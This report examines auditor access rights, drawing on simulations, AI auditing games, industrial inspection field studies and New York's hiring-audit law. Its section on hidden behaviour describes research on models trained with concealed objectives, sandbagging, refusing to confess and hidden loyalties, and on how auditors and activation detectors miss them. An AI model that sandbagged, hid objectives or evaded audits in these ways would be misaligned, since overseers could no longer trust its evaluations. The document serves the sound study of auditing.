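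Uneven gaps in the records also distort the results. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values of the five most important inputs for the disadvantaged group only, 72% of estimates stayed within the original interval. This share was 25% when the auditor had no access to the model or its outputs and had to build a replica.

The worst results came from synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. Companies and auditors like synthetic data because it seems to protect individuals while giving the auditor a full table. One generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair whether the real disparity was low or high. The other three picked up some of the difference but understated it. In the high-disparity cases, fewer than 1% of estimates from any generator fell within the original interval. An auditor who trusted these records would give false assurance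 and could not detect the error from the records alone.

However, an audit can protect privacy and still be accurate. In another part of the simulation, the auditor received only the total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions the model had made for each group. The researchers added random noise to these totals using differential privacy, a method that limits what anyone can learn about a particular person from the published figures. The auditor still reached the right conclusion unless the noise was extreme or the sample was small.

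Outside simulations, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of totals in 2021 to examine an algorithm that the tax authority used to detect childcare-benefit fraud. Its assessment served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But totals allow only the comparisons that someone chose in advance, and they can't show why a model treats two groups differently.

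The simulations test each defect separately, but a real data set may have several, so they probably understate the problem in that respect. They are also artificial, since the researchers produced the high-disparity cases by reassigning people's race in the data. Even so, a right to "data" that lets the auditee decide how to reduce or disguise it could make an audit less reliable than a right to a few accurate totals would.

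### Searching for hidden behaviour

Finding out whether a model has a problem that nobody has described is harder than auditing it for fairness, where the auditor knows what to measure. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find the flaw without being told what it is.

Several later auditing games build on one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model inputs through an API did not.

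This is good evidence that deep access can reveal something that queries miss, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because the experiment had only one model and one team without deep access. If one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. The data alone may be very useful. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits could not reveal a hidden loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured, whereas a check of the training data flagged suspicious examples, though very few.

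Auditors can fail even when they have access to a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters because companies and governments use such tests to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a small team of auditors received five models, including their weights. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, but some of the five behaved oddly in ways that could mislead the auditors.

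After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they declared fit to deploy was sandbagging. They relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Detectors that read the models' activations gave better indications, but the models' odd habits set off false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust the detectors enough to act on them.

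The organisers then gave the auditors another 80 person-hours and let them train the models. The auditors took the model they had recommended and trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. Its performance rose sharply, and their confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagging model and finished with two out of five. They did not have time to train every model on every test, and a later analysis suggests that they would probably have caught the second sandbagging model if they had done so.

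Training is not a reliable test of sandbagging either, because it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues think it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, and they warn that one cannot estimate a detection rate from a few models and one team of auditors. The game still shows that "white-box access" is too broad a term to define an access right. An auditor who may inspect the weights but lacks the permission or time to train the model cannot use the method that worked best here.

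### When queries do as well or better

One large comparison of auditing tools favours black-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each audit, it could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success, so wrong guesses didn't lower the score.

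With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were relatively easy to audit, but did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly not to confess.

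One hidden behaviour was to give researchers at the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. But the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models when it had a tool that made them write the user's side of the conversation. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test.

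The white-box tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool identified internal features connected with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so better auditors may get more out of the same tools.

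The black-box tools also require that the auditor be able to bypass the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply, and a company could offer black-box access that allows neither. The gap between 35.5% and 58.0% is therefore partly due to a difference between two kinds of access that are both usually called black-box.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pando* why internal access adds so little. If a model will reveal its behaviour when asked in the right way, a tool that examines its internals adds nothing. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a secret rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict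 others.

When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact influenced the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove that such a tool can improve even a perfect auditor's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's past answers and explanations. If the tool only repeats information from the model's own explanations, both I and the gain are zero.

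An auditor generally doesn't know in advance whether a model's statements about itself are truthful. White-box access is a safeguard in case they aren't, although in this experiment it added only a few points even then. It adds little when the statements are truthful.

For simple prediction models, the ability to run calculations may matter more than access to the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit small networks that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage. The researchers had simulated the patients and planted a false pattern in some of the networks. With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered the pattern in all 39 runs, and it did as well with queries alone as with the weights. Given the weights but no tool, it became unreliable once a network had 3,457 weights, a tiny number by modern standards.

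In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same researchers then repeated the exercise with records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Astra audited 24 models with a planted flaw and 8 without, using only queries. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A script the researchers had written to look for those kinds of flaw found all 24.

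False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. However, it ranked the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, and a program can check each report with further queries, so sorting the list would take little effort.

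The planted flaws were large, the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the auditor always received the model's actual answers. A hospital checking an ordinary risk calculator from a cooperative vendor may well work under similar conditions. But a regulator who suspects the vendor of tampering with the answers can't assume they are the model's own, and the experiment on falsified answers suggests that she could query the model extensively without noticing the tampering.

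### From planted flaws to real ones

All these games use planted flaws, and the method of planting affects the result. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although the hidden behaviours were the same. That difference is larger than the improvement from the best tool. Nobody knows which type is more like a real model whose flaws were not planted.

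Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that put white-box tools at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that they had lost much of their ability to reason naturally. The researchers retrained them with a method that kept the secret rule but did less damage. One white-box tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the poor results for white-box tools may therefore come from damage to the test models.

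The experiments can also overstate how much auditors would find. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges on its own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for predicting what an auditor would find in a commercial product.

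The experiments test only the first step from access to better risk management, which is whether auditors detect a problem. The models have no customers, so the experiments can't measure whether auditors would find a problem in time to prevent harm. They also involve no company that has to decide whether to delay a launch or pay for a repair.

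## Field studies from other industries: inspection rights and auditor independence

Nobody has yet run a trial of how AI companies and their auditors behave when a bad report has serious consequences. But in other industries, regulators have sometimes changed the rules for some firms and not others, and researchers have compared the two groups. Some of these studies examined changes in whom the auditor depended on, others examined changes in how often inspectors came, and a few compared countries that admitted inspectors with those that didn't.

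### Auditors the factory cannot choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings in a format fixed by regulation. The factory picks and pays the auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

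In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report an experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system for two years and left the other 240 on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
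| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | An independent team repeats 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

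Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the independent teams to factories on the old system. This gave them a second reading from the same place at nearly the same time, which audit studies almost never have. For dust from boilers, the old system's auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings.

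Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the repeat readings at these factories met the standard, but the auditors reported 84.5% compliance. Assuming they never reported a compliant reading as a violation, the auditors had passed about 29 of every 44 violations, a false assurance rate of roughly 65%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 81%, and its false assurance rate was about 14% by the same rough calculation.

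In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. They reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new one, so the new system's effect didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also responded. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories on the new system. The margin of error around that estimate is wide, with a range that nearly includes zero, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

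The share of readings within the limit, however, rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because honest reports were most likely to lead the regulator to act against them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

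This is the best causal evidence that auditor independence matters, but the researchers could not test the parts of the new system separately, and they doubt that each would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would get more work whatever the fee, and a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the sampling. There is weaker evidence about the effect of the bonus. Reported pollution at the factories on the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began.

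Auditors had the same access under both systems. Those in the old system could enter the factory and sample the same outlets, and they filled in the same standard form. They had little reason to use that access, so giving them more would probably have achieved nothing.

### Who pays and who has been there before

Clothing and toy brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a labour standard that forbids both.

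Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite this case and examine what makes such auditors report more or fewer violations. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Each factory was audited at least twice, so they could compare reports on the same factory under different conditions.

The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would report about one more than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. All-female and mixed teams reported 6% to 7% more than all-male teams. Unannounced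 visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The 8% difference is much smaller than the 81% in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but the settings also differ. In Gujarat, the factory both chose and paid the auditor. In the supply-chain data, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually could not choose its auditor. If this explains the gap, letting a factory choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay for the audit.

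The study is observational, and nobody repeated the audits, so it can't show how many violations the auditors missed. A returning auditor might report less because she has become friendly with the managers or stopped noticing familiar problems, or because the factory has repaired what she found last time. To account for this, Short and colleagues control for how many audits each factory had already had. Each further audit found fewer violations, about one fewer on the second and almost three fewer by the fourth. The factories may have been making repairs, or they may have learned what to hide.

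### More inspections

The main evidence against assuming that more scrutiny is always better also comes from Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment by the same economists with the same regulator, covering 960 factories, including those in the audit study. The economists doubled the rate of government inspections at half of the factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The inspectors' powers did not change, so the experiment isolates the effect of inspection frequency.

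Compliance rose only slightly at the factories that received extra inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* estimates in its supplement that pollution fell by less than 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error about ten times as large. Officials didn't know which factories received the extra inspections, so they had not treated them more leniently.

The researchers suspect that the random visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. But they found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Inspectors'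 judgement would presumably have been more valuable with better information.

Random inspections worked much better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit just after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the inspection with the drop.

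Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had, and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. He and his colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the chance of staying in business.

The two results are easier to reconcile because the studies added different kinds of inspection. In California, researchers compared workplaces that got a random inspection with workplaces that didn't. In Gujarat, the factories already got about 1.2 inspections a year, so the experiment mostly added second and third visits. Moderate violations there were also unlikely to bring severe penalties. A first visit from an inspector who can impose a fine may have more effect than another visit from one who rarely does.

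Neither study varied whether inspectors could enter. The Californian study shows the effect of using an inspection right, but it cannot show how much of that effect came from finding hazards and how much from alarming managers.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2017) uses machine learning to predict which US workplaces would benefit most from a federal inspection. It estimates that sending inspectors to those workplaces could prevent 66% more injuries at the inspected sites for the same money. That figure comes from a simulation, and no agency had tried the method in the field.

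### Countries that kept inspectors out

Accounting comes closest to a direct test of access. After a series of corporate frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers and interview the staff who did the audits. The law also covers foreign auditors, but some governments barred the inspectors, citing sovereignty. As a result, auditors with similar legal duties were inspected in some countries but not in others.

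Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this difference to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. An early version of the study, *Blind Spots*, describes two kinds of bad news that auditors may report. A going-concern opinion warns that the client might not survive, and a material weakness is a serious flaw in the controls that should keep errors out of its accounts. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report both, after allowing for the clients' economic circumstances. The two groups of countries had not differed in this way before the inspections began. The effect appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that did not.

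Both measures are warnings that an auditor can give before a serious failure occurs. A company can have a material weakness for years before a false figure appears in its accounts, so a material weakness is a leading indicator in the sense used for AI audits. Of the field evidence, this comes closest to showing that access produces earlier warnings, although it doesn't measure how much earlier.

The study still compares countries that chose their own policy, and a government that shuts out foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that began to matter after 2002. Its measures are also open to criticism. Aobdia, who had access to the PCAOB's own inspection data, found in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* that audits with going-concern opinions had more deficiencies. He suggests that auditors may use these opinions as a disclaimer to protect themselves. If so,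 more going-concern opinions don't necessarily mean better audits.

The evidence on material weaknesses is stronger. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors had criticised their audits of those controls. The additional adverse opinions went to clients whose controls did have material weaknesses. Audit fees also rose.

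Lamoreaux treats access as the threat of an inspection, but an actual inspection seems to have a further effect. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality...?* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examines companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. Audit quality for these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat. The auditors had apparently changed their general practice, not only their work on files that an American inspector might open. In Gujarat, by contrast, audit firms applied different standards of honesty to different clients at the same time.

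China was the most important country to refuse inspections. Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges if inspectors could not examine their auditors, and the Chinese authorities allowed inspections in 2022. In May 2023, the PCAOB reported on the first eight audits it had inspected. It found serious deficiencies in all four at KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. The rate of such deficiencies that year at the four biggest firms in the United States was 26%.

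Eight audits are too few to give a precise deficiency rate, and the PCAOB did not pick them at random. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. But investors had relied on these firms' opinions for years, and nobody outside China had been able to check how well founded they were. The PCAOB gained access through a credible threat to the companies' listings, after a legal mandate without such a threat had failed for years.

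### When the inspector's own independence is in doubt

The PCAOB's power to inspect American auditors has not changed, but it now finds serious deficiencies less often at the biggest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the share of these firms' inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025, and from 28% to 5% at Ernst & Young. The post estimates the odds of such a fall across the four firms happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

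In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The board approved the four reports on dates up to nine weeks apart instead of on a single day. The post cites this as one reason to suspect that the board removed findings its inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The firms may have improved, as they had in the two previous years. The law keeps the process confidential, so the public can't compare the draft reports with the final ones.

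In Gujarat, the researchers could tell whether a good result reflected a clean factory or a dishonest auditor because someone had repeated the measurements. Here, no one repeats the inspections, so a fall in the number of findings could mean that audits improved or that the inspector became more timid. The same ambiguity would affect a government body that inspected AI companies and published only its conclusions.

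### Applying the findings to AI

Surprise repeat checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. The typical repeat came ten days after the audit, at the same outlet and with the same method. An AI developer can change a model's instructions or safety filters in that time, and then the two auditors would be examining different systems. Repeat checks are meant to make auditors more independent, but they also depend on access, because the developer would have to keep a copy of the exact version the first auditor tested, with its surrounding software, and give the second auditor a right to use it.

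Paying auditors for accuracy also depends on agreed standards. Gujarat's limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the regulator could pay auditors for accuracy because a second team could measure the same quantity. A second AI auditor could similarly rerun a test of how often a hiring model rejects women. But rerunning a test wouldn't settle whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are adequate, so a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would encourage the first to guess her opinion. Short and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem and left out several categories of violation, such as breaches of the right to organise, because auditors applied them differently in different countries.

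Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day, whereas an auditor may need weeks to understand a frontier company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the auditor has to spend time learning a client's books. In the supply-chain study, returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations, which gives a rough estimate of how much longer assignments might miss. A newcomer who didn't understand the system could easily miss more than that. An outside body could assign an auditor for a single term of several years, which would give her time to learn the system and no reason to please the company.

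Speed is a more serious obstacle. One Gujarat factory's file records an inspection in September 2008, a closure order four months later, new equipment, two more inspections, a second closure order and permission to reopen in June 2009, more than nine months after the first inspection. A developer releasing a major model every 110 days, an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, would have released two more in that time. The inspectors' findings might then concern a model that nobody uses, though a weakness in the developer's procedures could well still affect its newer models.

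More frequent visits would help with this only if inspectors knew where to look, as the second Gujarat experiment suggests. A factory's chimney stays in one place and emits the same few pollutants, but the risk in an AI company may shift from one product to another between visits, so last year's audit would be a poor guide to where to look. With continuous access to logs and change records, inspectors could identify which systems to examine next. None of the field studies tested such access, but the Gujarat regulator's poor information about its factories is a reason to expect it to be useful.

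## Mandatory algorithm audits in New York City and the European Union

New York City has required algorithm audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union began requiring them for the largest online platforms and search engines the same year. An auditor in New York has to work with whatever the employer and its software vendor agree to provide, while an auditor under the EU law has a right to access the platform's data and premises.

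### What New York's bias audit computes

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

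The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

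Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, argue in the paper *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose that half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

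Merging data from different jobs can hide bias too. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two positions, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool advances 50 men and 30 women for the first position, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. Each position has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the combined figures are 80 men and 80 women, a ratio of 1.0. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the city's official example appears to have auditors merge data this way, even across employers, although American employment standards already treat each position separately.

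Auditors need little access to evidence under Local Law 144, which requires only a few tables of ratios. To produce them, an auditor needs a list of applicants with their sex, their race and the tool's decision, but not the model or its code. Some auditors go further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for these audits that also cover governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that a purely mathematical test doesn't capture the effects of bias.

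### What the auditor may not demand

Even that evidence has been hard to get. The law imposes duties only on employers, because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools from such companies. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that employers and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or how the tool works. The law gives auditors no right to demand this information from the vendor. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access or what evidence they should collect. The rules also don't specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

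In the second half of 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in this system, most of them providers of audits and related services. *Auditing Work* (2024) reports that vendors resisted handing over data they considered proprietary or sensitive. One interviewee called vendor cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and described having to be aggressive to get the necessary data. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors kept necessary data from them. Some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after the early results showed a problem.

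The data often did not exist, because some employers don't record applicants' race or sex. One interviewee described clients who concluded from this that their tools couldn't be biased. The city forbids auditors to infer these characteristics, but interviewees said that auditors often inferred them from applicants' names anyway. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

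The choice of data also leaves room for manipulation. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows from a client's records that give excellent results, because the city's guidance barely covers sampling. A right to the complete records would let an honest auditor make sure that the client hadn't selected favorable rows, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest auditor from selecting them.

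These accounts explain how missing access weakens an audit, but they can't show how often this happens. The researchers sent 42 invitations and found some interviewees through their own contacts. Several auditors with published reports declined to take part.

### Why few audits are public

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. They confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

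About 95% of the employers in the study had no published audit, but this doesn't show that they were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

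As in Dye's model of disclosure, employers with bad results can hide among those that have nothing to disclose, and they have a financial reason to do so. A single violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the city had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

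In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, so the researchers suspected that employers were publishing mainly favourable audits.

Published results look less uniformly favourable in a larger collection. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier study's result than it seems, because 53% is a share of audits, while the earlier 2.3% (9 in 386) is a share of individual ratios. The earlier study had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one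 low ratio. Some employers evidently do publish unfavourable figures, but publication could still be selective, since nobody knows what the unpublished audits found.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues also show that many of the published figures are weak evidence. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked information on the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

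To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rate that each group could have had. Suppose a tool advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the auditor doesn't know the sex of another 20 applicants. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advanced all 20, it advanced 60 of 120 women, and the ratio rises to 1.0. The general formula for the selection rate of a group is

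selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x),

where x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

In the audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group. The figure was 28% under the assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants. Under either assumption, a reader can't treat a published ratio above 0.8 as proof that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

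Audit reports often leave out small groups because the rules let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers in the study by Wright and colleagues omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous people. The exclusion makes statistical sense because a ratio for a handful of applicants is mostly noise, but it leaves these groups without the protection of the audit.

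An employer that lacks enough historical data may have its tool audited on "test data", a term the rules barely define. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the scores of fictional applicants came from a random-number generator, and in another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Such an audit would presumably give much the same result for a biased tool as for a fair one, so readers who take it as evidence of fairness would be falsely assured.

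Most reports (75%) used historical data, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Employers can set different cut-off scores, so a pooled audit may reveal little about the tool's effect at any one employer. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

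Other gaps make it hard to follow a tool over time. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose that date. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. These audits can't show whether hiring became fairer after the law took effect, and without a version number for the tool, even a change in its ratios would be hard to interpret.

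Some of these faults come from a lack of access and others from weak rules or careless work. More than half of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because it compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the counts printed beside it. A right to see the vendor's records would have helped with the missing data but not with the arithmetic errors.

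### Auditors without a common standard

The problems in New York reflect the state of the profession. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that conducted algorithm audits or did closely related work. They describe a field so poorly defined that outsiders struggle to verify a company's claim that its product has been audited. They recommend, among other things, that governments require independent audits against clear standards and accredit auditors. New York requires independent audits but has no system for accrediting the people who conduct them.

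As a result, the interviewees in *Auditing Work* disagreed about what an auditor is. Some produced only the required tables, some also advised clients on how to reduce bias, and others prepared clients for an audit by somebody else. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers even had another of their own departments do early audits, arguing that it was independent enough.

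Closeness to the client also had advantages. One interviewee said that working with clients on their record-keeping made better audits possible. Others said that the audits led companies to document their systems for the first time and gave ordinary employees a say in how the company used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. These are the clearest signs that the law changed behaviour, and each change came from the obligation to be audited rather than from an auditor's findings.

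Some auditors also present weak evidence as a clean result. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything. An auditor following the practice Gomez and colleagues recommend would have reported a limitation or issued a disclaimer of opinion.

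### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, but the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand documents. The department depends on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of.

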